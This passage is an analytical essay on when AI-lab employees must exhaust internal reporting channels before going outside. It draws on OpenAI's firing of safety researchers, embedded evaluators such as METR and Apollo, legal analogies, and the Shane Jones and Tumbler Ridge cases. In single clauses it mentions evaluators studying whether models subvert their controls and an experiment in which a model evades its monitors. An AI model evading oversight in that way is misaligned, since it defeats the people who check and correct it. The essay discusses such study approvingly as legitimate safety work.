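OpenAI replied the next day. It said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company released a memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns.

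OpenAI has given few specifics. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to METR. These statements are hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard in the meeting, but they don't quite contradict him, because "went beyond" allows that some of the alleged violations involved METR.

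Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has not published its investigation, the researchers' evidence is mostly their own word, and METR declined to comment. It would also be premature to call the three researchers whistleblowers. They say the company punished them for doing ordinary work, and they don't claim that they went to METR to expose wrongdoing. If they are right that OpenAI never put the full accusations to them, the company made the same mistake that WilmerHale found in the old board's dismissal of Altman.

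*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), argues that the firings show the danger of voluntary oversight, under which a company shares only what it wants to. Koch founded AIWI, the whistleblower support group, and the argument assumes a good deal about what the three fired employees shared. But the worry doesn't depend entirely on their innocence, because an evaluator learns much less if the employees who understand the systems are afraid to talk, and colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe.

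OpenAI also has a fair case. A lab has to be able to decide which records evaluators see, or it will open very few. An employee who shares material that the lab's agreement with evaluators doesn't cover, even with people he trusts, makes the next agreement harder to get. This is a good reason to have rules, but employees can only follow rules that exist when they act. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say it was still writing them. A dated copy of the policy would be better evidence on this point than any of the statements so far.

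### What employees may tell evaluators now

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR a week after the letter. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that six METR staff have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues on that team. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work and can't veto its reports, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information.

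If the engineer worked there, she could apparently tell a METR evaluator about the skipped test without breaking any rule. The evaluator might be able to look for the missing result.

OpenAI's terms are stricter. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

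For the engineer, this could be worse than the hotline. She would have identified herself, and the company would learn that she wanted to speak to an evaluator before the evaluator learned why. The risk to her would depend largely on whether Apollo had to tell a neutral contact or someone close to the executive who cancelled the test.

Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule is sensible, since an evaluator shouldn't publish office rumours as findings, but it means that what the engineer says is mostly useful as a lead. Apollo would still need access to the logs for that release.

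OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that they have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally, and that the industry has no standards for such work yet. Korbak said that Altman overpromised in September and that the company was quietly withdrawing the promise. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the labs, agrees that the programme falls short of the promise but thinks it may well satisfy the weaker commitment in the White House accord.

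Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more promising route for employees. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and it can take disagreements about access or redactions directly to the committee. This bypasses Compliance, which filters employees' concerns. But Transluce has only six weeks and is studying one set of alignment evaluations, so a concern about a skipped test from that set might reach the committee this way, while one about a skipped cybersecurity test probably would not.

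### Legal protection

American law mostly treats outside safety evaluators as third parties, even if they work alongside employees. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research institute LawAI, wrote after the firings that the law protects Californian whistleblowers who disclose information to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. As Nolan quotes him, he did not say that OpenAI was right to fire the three, because he didn't know what they had shared or with whom.

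METR evaluators are not on California's list of protected recipients, however much access they have. The engineer's earlier report to her manager may still be protected, but that protection doesn't prevent the company from disciplining her for a separate conversation with METR.

Bullock's view seems right for outside organisations in general. If any group that called itself a safety organisation could lawfully receive a lab's secrets, the lab would have almost no control over those secrets. His view is less convincing for an evaluator that the lab has chosen, vetted and bound to confidentiality. A legislature could protect employees who answer such an evaluator's questions on the subject the lab has agreed to, and this would expose little that the lab hasn't already decided to share.

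Under section 43C of Britain's Employment Rights Act, a worker who follows a procedure authorised by her employer and discloses wrongdoing to someone else is treated as having told her employer. A lab in London could therefore make an outside evaluator such as METR part of its internal channel by writing it into the lab's reporting procedure. General encouragement to share information with evaluators might not be enough. The EU's whistleblowing directive also lets an outside organisation run a company's internal channel, so under both laws a channel is internal if the company has authorised it, whoever employs the person receiving the report.

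### Which conversations help to exhaust internal channels?

The exhaustion condition is meant to give the company a chance to correct itself, so a conversation counts towards it only if the concern reaches someone who can act for the company.

| Whom she tells | Can they receive the concern? | Can they act on it? | Does it help to exhaust internal channels? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator, within the agreed scope | Yes | They can investigate and tell the company's leaders | Yes, once it reaches leaders who can act |
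| The same evaluator, outside that scope | Informally at best | Rarely | No |
| Her own lawyer | Yes, in confidence | They can write to the company or a regulator for her | Only if they write to the company |
| Independent adviser, such as AIWI | Yes, as a question without secrets in it | No, they only advise | No |

Suppose METR is reviewing the release and, within the scope of that review, asks the engineer whether the test ran. She should answer truthfully, and doing so doesn't make her a whistleblower, just as answering an auditor doesn't make an accountant one. If METR then includes the missing test in its findings and sends them to the board, the company has had a chance to respond, even though she never wrote to a director herself. But she has to find out whether METR reported it. If it didn't, she can't infer from the company's silence whether its leaders would have acted.

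An evaluator is also good at catching mistakes, since it has expertise and no stake in the release schedule. If METR tells her that another test covered the same risk, her case is weaker and she should take that seriously. But evaluators differ in independence. METR takes no money from Anthropic for its work there, whereas Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

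The auditors promised under the White House accord could audit internal controls by sampling closed hotline reports and checking what happened to them, which model evaluators don't do. This would probably help the engineer more than having another person to report to, because the labs don't publish what happens to reports. The accord is voluntary, so these checks would depend on the companies giving the auditors access.

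If METR's agreement with a lab covers one training run and an engineer there tells a METR researcher over dinner about a different model, she has given confidential information to a private third party. Telling METR does less damage than telling a newspaper, and METR may understand the information better than a regulator would. But METR has no power to investigate something the lab hasn't opened to it, and she has no clear legal protection. If she has good enough reason to skip the internal channels, she will usually do better to tell the Attorney General. She can still ask the researcher a general question, such as how serious it would be to release a model without a particular kind of test.

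Seeing a lawyer does not count as going outside, because the lawyer must normally keep what the employee says secret and the company loses nothing. The lawyer has to be her own, since the company's legal department is an internal channel and its lawyers represent the company. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields her from liability under trade secret law if she discloses a secret to a lawyer in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That condition could matter a great deal at an AI lab, where what worries her may be dangerous but legal. British law protects disclosures that a worker makes while obtaining legal advice.

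A lawyer can also act for the engineer. Anyone who wants to claim an SEC award anonymously must have one. A lawyer can write to management, as Brigitte Heinisch's did. Heinisch used the internal channel when her lawyer sent that letter, not when she consulted the lawyer. But a lawyer usually can't tell the engineer whether the missing test matters.

AIWI's advice service puts questions from anonymous insiders to independent experts, and insiders are supposed to ask them without revealing anything confidential. AIWI's survey of insiders suggests a need for the service. The experts can't see the lab's logs, though, so they can tell an insider how much a given test normally matters but not whether anyone ran it. A very specific question may also identify the insider, and if no lawyer is involved, a court could more easily make an adviser hand over what the insider wrote.

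She should also ask who will see her question. AIWI discloses that it evaluated OpenAI's 2024 reporting policy and discussed the results with the company's leadership. Outside groups get policies improved through such contacts, and the contacts are no evidence that AIWI would pass on what an insider told it. But AIWI cannot order a lab to run a test, and the lab learns nothing if it never sees her question. The best time to ask is probably before her first internal report, when the answer can still change whom she tells and what she writes down.

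## When is internal reporting futile from the start?

An adviser might also tell the engineer not to report internally at all. An employee could have any of six grounds for this:

- No internal channel exists for the concern.
- The recipient did the wrong, or depends on the person who did.
- Someone would destroy the evidence.
- The recipient has no power to fix the problem.
- The harm would happen before anyone could respond.
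- The leaders already know and have made their decision.

Two of these grounds are different from futility, though people tend to call them all by that name. If the manager would tamper with the logs, or the model is about to hurt someone, an internal report might still get a result eventually, but the evidence could be lost or the person hurt by then. Warning a guilty manager can ruin the case, while a futile report mostly wastes time. Most of the grounds also excuse the engineer only from using one channel or from waiting, so she could still tell someone inside the company.

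### What each ground excuses

Hardly any employee of a large lab can say that no channel exists, because nearly everyone has a manager. A more realistic problem is that the lab's policy doesn't cover the employee's concern. xAI's policy, for example, seems to leave out dangers that break no law. An employee with such a concern could still write to an executive, but she would have no procedure to protect her.

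If the engineer's manager cancelled the test, she can't expect him to investigate himself. She doesn't have to rely on him, but she still has to look for someone he doesn't control. His conflict of interest makes internal reporting futile only if he also controls every other channel.

The risk to evidence affects whom she tells first. She could give a regulator enough detail to ask for the right logs, then tell the company once the logs are safe. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime in the United States. That should deter most managers from deleting anything, but it may not deter them from quietly running the test late.

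If harm is imminent, an employee doesn't have to wait for the company to answer before she contacts an official. In most cases she should still report internally, because the company can usually act faster than any official. She can email the safety team and the Attorney General at the same time.

Reporting to someone who lacks the power to fix a problem may still be useful. For example, a safety researcher who can't stop a release may be able to read the logs. The case for futility is much stronger when nobody in the company could provide the remedy. If an employee wants every lab to slow down at once, even her own board can't order that.

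### *McCarthy v. Madigan*

Courts have decided when people may skip a similar step, and two of their tests are useful here, though only as analogies. Neither applies to employees who report wrongdoing, so the engineer could not rely on either to keep her job.

*McCarthy v. Madigan* (1992) concerned a federal prisoner, John McCarthy, who sued prison officials for money over his medical care. He had not first used the prison system's complaint procedure, which had short deadlines and could not pay him anything. The US Supreme Court let him sue. It explained that courts normally make people use an agency's own remedies first, because this respects the agency's authority and saves judges' time, but that three kinds of circumstances weigh heavily against doing so:

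1. Going to the agency first would unduly harm the person's later case, for example because the agency could take indefinitely long, or because the person would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime.
2. There is some doubt about whether the agency has the power to give effective relief.
3. The agency is biased or has already decided the issue.

These cover most of the engineer's possible grounds. Imminent harm and lost evidence both fit under the first. For the third, the Court cited *Houghton v. Shafer* (1968). The appeal required of the prisoner in that case would have been futile because the process ended with the state's Attorney General, who had already told the court that the prison had applied its rules correctly.

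The analogy is imperfect in two ways. Congress gives an agency the authority to decide certain questions, and a company has no comparable right to judge its own conduct first, so an employee should arguably be excused from exhausting internal procedures more easily than a prisoner. But McCarthy went to a court, where the officials could defend themselves before any ruling, and a company gets no such hearing before a newspaper publishes a story. The test therefore fits a confidential report to a regulator better than an interview with a reporter.

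Congress later made the rule for prisoners much stricter. Under the new statute, the Supreme Court held in *Booth v. Churner* (2001) that a prisoner who wants only money must still use a procedure that cannot award money, as long as it can take some action on his complaint. Under this rule, an employee would have to report to anyone who could take any action, even just writing a memo. That seems too demanding for safety concerns. The test should be whether the recipient could get the danger dealt with, even if not in the way the employee would prefer.

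### Counting conflicted directors

The other test comes from Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. A shareholder who thinks the directors have harmed the company can sue them on its behalf, but must normally ask the board to bring the case first. The shareholder may skip this request, called a demand, if it would be futile.

In *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg* (2021), a union pension fund sued over a plan that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his Facebook shares and keep control of the company. Facebook had dropped the plan after other shareholders challenged it, at a cost of roughly $90 million in legal fees. The fund wanted the directors to repay this money and had not made a demand. The Delaware Supreme Court told judges to ask three questions about each director:

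1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such a likelihood of liability?

If the answer to any of the questions is yes for at least half of the board, the shareholder need not make a demand. The pension fund lost because it had not shown this.

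Suppose the engineer's lab has seven directors, and her complaint is that the chief executive ordered the release without the test to meet a target for his bonus. Three of the seven have a conflict of interest: the chief executive, the company's president, who works for him, and an investor whose fund depends on the chief executive's other business. Under Delaware's rule, asking the board would not be futile, because the other four could outvote them.

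Now suppose that a fourth director, a professor, runs an institute that gets most of its money from the chief executive's foundation. If the professor could not afford to lose that money, the professor is conflicted too. That brings the total to four of the seven directors, a majority, so a shareholder could skip the board.

The engineer may not know about the grant, but the court requires specific facts. The pension fund pointed out that the director Reed Hastings ran Netflix, which bought advertising on Facebook, and that he favoured letting founders keep control of their companies. The court did not think this was enough to show that he lacked independence from Zuckerberg. Nor would a director be conflicted just because he had carelessly voted for a bad decision, since Facebook's charter, like those of most Delaware companies, protected directors from having to pay damages for carelessness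 alone. A director who approved the engineer's release without knowing about the missing test might be more upset than anyone to learn of it.

The majority matters in Delaware because a board has to vote on whether to sue, but the engineer is asking for much less. A single independent director could ask for the logs and embarrass the others into running the test, so writing to one of the three unconflicted directors might help even when the other four are conflicted. But three conflicted directors could suppress the engineer's complaint if one of them chairs the board and controls its agenda. The number of conflicted directors is a good starting point, but who reads the report first may matter more.

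Delaware shareholders also have a reason to skip the board that does not apply to employees. A shareholder who makes a demand is treated as accepting that the board was fit to consider it, and can then challenge only the way the board refused. An employee who reports to the board without result can still argue that its members were conflicted, so the case for skipping the board has to rest on the harm that reporting to it would do to her or other people.

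### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The hardest ground for futility to assess is that a lab's leaders already know about the concern. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after about three years working on model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build AI that could improve itself.

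Senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. A few days later, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on CNN that he agreed with far more of Coxon's view than he rejected, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

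It is not known whether Coxon first raised his concerns through a formal internal channel at either company. The closest evidence is TIME's interview *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, in which he said he had discussed his decision to leave with "many" colleagues. He said people at Anthropic debated the risks openly, while OpenAI was more guarded, partly because its staff leaked more. In ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), he estimated that the big risks came up in conversation about twice a week.

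Conversations like these don't amount to a report, because under TU Delft's wording of De George's rule, an employee has to make both the threat and her objection clear to a superior. Coxon also had little time to do this at Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there four months, while TechSpot (2026) dates his move to July, which would make it about two. So there is no public evidence that he exhausted Anthropic's channels by using them, and any defence on this point has to be that he was excused from doing so.

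He may not have needed an excuse. Coxon acknowledged that he was not revealing any secrets, as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (2026) points out. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that it would have to cut corners later. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition, which requires non-public information about wrongdoing, he was closer to a public critic than a whistleblower. Former employees do not usually have to clear their opinions about the industry with their old company's board.

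One of his charges does resemble a disclosure. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives soften their language in the press but express fear in private. A company could correct this by speaking more frankly, so an internal complaint would not have been futile. The executives' fear was not much of a secret, though, since Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both signed a public statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction.

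### What could a report have added?

Suppose Coxon's warning had depended on confidential information, so that the exhaustion condition clearly applied. If Coxon had sent Amodei a memo warning that AI might kill everyone and that the labs were racing, it would have added little to what Amodei already believed. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government in July to support a way to slow development. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned the day before Coxon's posts that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI.

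Most of the reasons for reporting internally first are weak in this situation. The company's own experts shared Coxon's diagnosis, so they were unlikely to catch a factual mistake in it. He accused no particular manager, so no manager needed a chance to reply. And no single company could carry out his remedy, which was for the leading labs to agree not to use their most powerful models to speed up development of the next ones.

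An internal report can still change a decision even if it contains no new facts. Its author might have a better argument, or might show the leaders that people they need are about to leave. The report might also lead them to explain their reasons, or reach directors who disagree with management. But Coxon was objecting to the reasoning on which Anthropic was founded, that somebody will build this technology and a careful company should do it first. He had no good reason to think that a message to the hotline would change that reasoning. The London researcher who objects to training the next model at all is in a similar position.

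The leaders agreed with Coxon more about the danger than about the remedy. As paddo notes, Coxon thought the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei wrote in an essay published on 12 September that pacing development did not mean halting training. From this, paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That now looks too harsh, because Amodei also proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, and METR's staff started work at Anthropic the following month. Coxon called the essay "a substantial step" towards what he wanted.

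Amodei published the essay four days after the resignation, but the July letter and the attack on Hugging Face had already given him reasons to write it. He may well have been working on it before Coxon posted anything, so the essay doesn't show that going public worked where an internal report would have failed. If he had already started it, his position was less settled than an employee could have known, and he might have been unusually receptive to a good internal memo that week.

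Leaders' existing knowledge therefore makes internal reporting futile only if they know the same facts as the employee, have decided the question she wants to raise, and would learn nothing new from her. Someone with a new experiment showing that a model evades its monitors has something to tell them. So does the engineer who knows about a skipped test, because a chief executive can sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone without knowing that his company skipped a test last month.

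Even when internal reporting is futile, that removes only one objection to going outside the lab. Coxon gave away no secrets, so he had little else to justify. If he had published details of how to train a more dangerous model, he could not have excused it by pointing out that his leaders shared his fears.

### Brian Martin's doubts about official channels

The social scientist Brian Martin distrusts formal procedures much more generally. In *Official Channels*, Martin (2020) argues that bodies such as grievance committees, ombudsmen and courts often give only the illusion of a solution, and that faith in them distracts people from better options. He recommends that people learn to deal with problems themselves, change their workplace culture and act together. His view comes partly from his years as president of Whistleblowers Australia, when he heard from whistleblowers every week.

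In 1993, Martin heard the story of Vince Neary, an engineer at State Rail, the New South Wales railway operator. In 1987 Neary told his superiors about unsafe signalling and what looked like fraud. Nobody investigated, and colleagues ignored or ostracised him. Two years later he complained to the chief executive, who set up a task force. It found no problems, but State Rail would not show Neary the task force's report. The state ombudsman then declined to investigate, and an anti-corruption commission announced an inquiry, then cancelled it. The Auditor-General did investigate and wrote a long report, but had no power to make State Rail change anything.

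In January 1991 Neary complained to State Rail again, and this time the resulting report vindicated him, but the reprisals got worse. Over the next two years the railway demoted him, referred him to psychiatrists, stopped his pay and finally dismissed him. He received a large settlement in 1995, on condition that he kept quiet about the dispute. Martin says there is little public information about whether anyone fixed the signals.

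Neary's story supports Martin's argument, but it isn't a reason to skip the internal step and go to a regulator. Most of the bodies that let Neary down were outside the railway, and the one report that cleared him after a fresh complaint was internal. If the engineer accepts Martin's view, she should be as doubtful about the Attorney General as about the hotline. Martin thinks the media are often the most effective route, and the July letter is a good example of the collective action he favours.

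Martin also heard mostly from people for whom the channels had failed. An engineer whose boss thanked him and repaired the signals would have had no reason to attend a support group. Martin's cases show that official channels can fail repeatedly and with serious consequences, but an employee can't use those cases to estimate how often this happens. Martin accepts that official channels can work, though he thinks they often don't.

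### Can employees judge futility for themselves?

A defender of the exhaustion condition can object that employees will get this judgement wrong. An angry or frightened employee has to predict how people she may never have met will react to a complaint they have not seen. If she decides they won't listen and goes to the press, she never finds out whether she was right, so she can't learn from any mistake.

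Boards sometimes act when they seem unlikely to. In 2023, half of OpenAI's board consisted of the chief executive and two people who worked under him. The board would have looked hopeless by Delaware's count of directors, but it dismissed him. Neary would have been justified in giving up on State Rail by 1991, but he would then have missed the report that proved him right.

This is a serious objection, but employees also make the opposite mistake of persisting with a futile channel. Martin describes Michael Spautz, a lecturer whose university dismissed him in 1980 after he alleged flaws in a professor's research. Spautz kept seeking justice for decades, mainly through the courts. Such persistence can waste years, and if the complaint is about safety, other people bear the risk meanwhile.

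The company can't make the judgement for her either, because the people running a captured channel would never admit that it was captured. In both legal analogies, before the case can go any further, a judge decides whether the person was right to skip the earlier step. The engineer's closest equivalent is a competent regulator. If she reports in confidence that the company skipped a test, and explains why she didn't trust its channels, the regulator can still ask the company about it quietly. A mistake about futility then does fairly little harm. The objection is therefore much stronger against an employee who goes to a newspaper on her own judgement than against one who goes to a regulator.

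### How much evidence should she need?

An employee's sincere belief that internal reporting would be futile is too low a standard. If it were enough, the most cynical employees could skip any channel, however good, while a trusting colleague with the same evidence would have to use it.

Requiring employees to show a record of similar reports that the company ignored would be too strict. The labs don't publish what happens to reports, and a new channel has no record, so the first few people to need it could never be excused from using it. A record is very good evidence when an employee has one, provided the earlier reports were similar. A company that ignored three complaints about office facilities might still act on a report of a missing safety test.

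Reasonable belief based on specific facts is a better standard, and New York and the United Kingdom use a similar one for several of their exceptions. The facts should be ones that an impartial colleague could check and would find worrying.

| Ground | Probably enough | Not enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No channel | The policy excludes her concern, and writing to an executive would leave her unprotected | She has not looked for the policy |
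| Captured recipient | The head of Compliance reports to the accused executive | The two are friendly |
| Lost evidence | The accused can edit the only copy of the logs | Companies sometimes cover things up |
| No power | The remedy needs a law or other companies' agreement | The recipient would need a superior's approval |
| Harm comes first | Hospitals are using the model, and she can explain how it could injure a patient soon | AI may be dangerous in the long run |
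| Leaders have decided | A written decision to release this model without this test | The chief executive often talks about AI risk |

How sure an employee must be that an internal report is futile should also depend on how much harm the report could do. A moderate chance that her manager would destroy the only evidence is enough to justify telling someone else first. If the worst likely result of emailing a director is that he ignores the email, she should be nearly certain that it would be useless before she skips it. If she fears retaliation for sending it, she needs less certainty.

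On this standard, if the executive who cancelled the test also supervises the head of Compliance, the engineer has enough evidence to skip Compliance, but not the directors unless she knows something specific about them too.

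## How many attempts and how much waiting are enough?

The engineer has to try the directors unless she has good evidence that they would ignore her. She doesn't have to keep trying forever, but no fixed number of attempts or weeks suits every concern. Two careful reports to different people can be enough, while ten emails to one manager who never replies may not be. How long she should wait depends mainly on how long it would take someone to check her claim and how soon the harm could happen.

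### What people do

Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, coded the records of 1,000 calls from 2009 and 2010 to Public Concern at Work, a British charity that advised people worried about wrongdoing at their workplace. In 868 of these cases, the person had raised the concern with someone.

| Attempt | People | Inside the organisation | Outside it | To a union |
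| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 868 | 89.6% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| Second | 484 | 72.3% | 23.8% | 3.9% |
| Third | 142 | 59.9% | 35.9% | 4.2% |
| Fourth | 22 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 4.5% |

More than half of these people tried at least twice, and most second attempts were still internal. About half went to their line manager first, and the most common choice for the second attempt was higher management. Vandekerckhove and Phillips conclude that people look for a more independent recipient each time rather than giving up on the organisation after one failure. The true number of attempts may be higher, because some callers probably tried again after their last call to the charity.

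Later attempts seemed to go a little better. After the first attempt, 16 per cent of callers thought that the wrongdoing had stopped or that a serious investigation was under way, compared with 25 per cent after the second. But the choice of recipient made more difference. On the second attempt, the figure was 14 per cent for line managers, 13 per cent for higher management, 31 per cent for specialist channels such as compliance teams and hotlines, and 59 per cent for regulators. The figures for specialist channels and regulators come from only 26 and 32 cases, and they mostly reflect callers' belief that a serious investigation was under way. Only about 6 per cent of those who went to a regulator at this stage said the wrongdoing had stopped.

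These figures make internal reporting look worse than it is, as Vandekerckhove and Phillips acknowledge, since someone whose manager fixed the problem had little reason to call an advice line. *Whistleblowing the inside story*, PCaW's report on its callers, found that the vast majority only ever raised their concern internally. Callers' behavior also doesn't settle what people ought to do, but requiring four or five internal attempts would demand far more than most of these callers managed, and those who persisted tended to face more dismissals and formal punishments as they went on.

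Successful whistleblowers in the United States also seem to report internally first. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, about 60 per cent of the people who received SEC awards in the 2021 fiscal year were insiders. Over 75 per cent of those insiders had either raised their concerns internally or known that people at the company were aware of the violations. The 75 per cent figure is hard to use because it combines these two groups, and people in the second may never have reported anything internally. It also leaves out everyone whose tip did not lead to an award.

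Every year from 2014, the SEC published the share of insiders who had first reported internally. It dropped the figure from its 2022 report without explanation, as Platt's *Going Dark(er)* (2023) points out, and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) doesn't include it either. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) describes an employee who kept reporting internally until the employer investigated and turned itself in to the SEC, but it doesn't give the number of attempts. The employee later received more than $37 million.

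### Silence, sham inquiries, partial fixes and refusals

Counting attempts ignores what the company did in reply, which matters more.

Silence is hard to interpret because the manager may have ignored the engineer's report, forgotten it, or spent the month looking into it. A reminder that asks for an answer by a certain date is a fair test. If that date passes without an answer, she can treat the silence as a failure to deal with the concern and take it to somebody else.

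A sham inquiry is one that could not have found the problem, for example because the executive who cancelled the test chose the investigator, who then closed the file without opening the logs. Vandekerckhove and Phillips found that when specialist channels started an investigation, at least half of the callers had no confidence in it. Some of those callers were probably wrong, since people can easily mistake an honest finding against them for a whitewash. The engineer should therefore ask what the investigator examined and whom they interviewed. If the investigator examined the logs and can tell her the result, the inquiry was not a sham, even if she dislikes the conclusion.

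When the company fixes only part of a problem, whether the channel has worked depends largely on what she asked for. Suppose the company runs the test late and the model passes, but nobody explains who cancelled it or whether the same thing happened with other models. The channel worked if she was worried about this model, but it hasn't worked yet if she was worried that executives can drop tests whenever they are in a hurry. In that case, she should make one more attempt, limited to the unresolved part. The partial fix also gives her some reason to be patient about the rest.

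When leaders consider an employee's concern and decline to act on it, she has exhausted the channel at that level, because repeating the concern is unlikely to change their minds. But their refusal should also make her less sure that she is right. If their reasons were good, she may have met the exhaustion condition and still have no good case for going outside the lab.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft

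Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, spent about three months trying to get the company to act on Copilot Designer, an image generator that used OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Most of the evidence comes from his letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), and the documents he attached to it.

- **Early December 2023:** Jones found a way around some of the guardrails that were supposed to stop DALL·E 3 from making harmful images. He reported it to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI himself. He did.
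- **14 December:** He posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend the model, and told his managers about it. His own manager said that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted at once and would email him its reasons. He deleted it. He says the email never came, although he kept asking for an explanation.
- **30 January 2024:** He wrote to two US senators, a congressman and the Attorney General of Washington state. He later met Senate staff.
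- **14 February:** He asked Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer temporarily, in a post on an internal forum for reaching senior leaders. It got more than 70,000 views.
- **6 March:** He wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and to the board committee on the same day.

During these months he also reported problems to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and met senior managers responsible for the tool. The prompt "car accident", for example, had produced an image of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car, and he sent the committee more than 200 such examples. When managers would not withdraw the tool, he asked for two smaller changes, a warning to users and a new rating for the Android app, since the existing rating described the app as suitable for everyone.

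O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, reported that Microsoft said it appreciated Jones's testing, was committed to addressing employees' concerns, and had recommended he use its "robust internal reporting channels". O'Brien quotes no response from OpenAI. CNBC successfully repeated Jones's tests, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), which independently supports his claims about the images. The evidence for how Microsoft treated his reports is mostly his own account.

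Jones did use internal channels, so the disagreement is about how good they were. He wrote that emails to the Office of Responsible AI went to five employees, and that senders got no tracking number and no expected reply date. A senior leader on Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to that team. If so, some of his reports could not have reached the people able to fix the tool. They should still count as attempts, because an employee who writes to the address her company gives her can't be expected to know that her message won't be forwarded.

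Jones received different kinds of response. The legal department didn't reply. Sending him to OpenAI was at best a partial fix, because it might have led to repairs to the model but did nothing about the product Microsoft was selling to the public. The managers who refused to withdraw the tool may have considered his concerns carefully, but Jones's letters don't record their reasons, so outsiders can't tell.

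By De George's strict rule, Jones went outside too early every time, because Microsoft's board didn't hear from him until the day he wrote to the FTC. That seems too harsh a judgment of the FTC letter. By then he had spent three months trying the responsible office, the product's managers and the forum, the tool was still in use, and the FTC could look into the matter without publishing anything. His LinkedIn post is harder to defend, because he published it about two weeks after finding the flaw and could have sent the same letter to OpenAI's directors privately first. He had also spoken to reporters by 6 March, before the committee or the FTC could have acted on his letters.

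### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge suspect

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user called Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar became the prime suspect in a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

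The *Journal* reported that the activity had not met the criteria for an imminent threat, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting to support their investigation. In April Altman apologised to the town in a letter.

It is still unclear who made the decision. The Decoder attributes it to management, but Fortune's summary of the same report suggests that the employees in the discussion made it themselves. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that lawsuits filed since then allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the claims.

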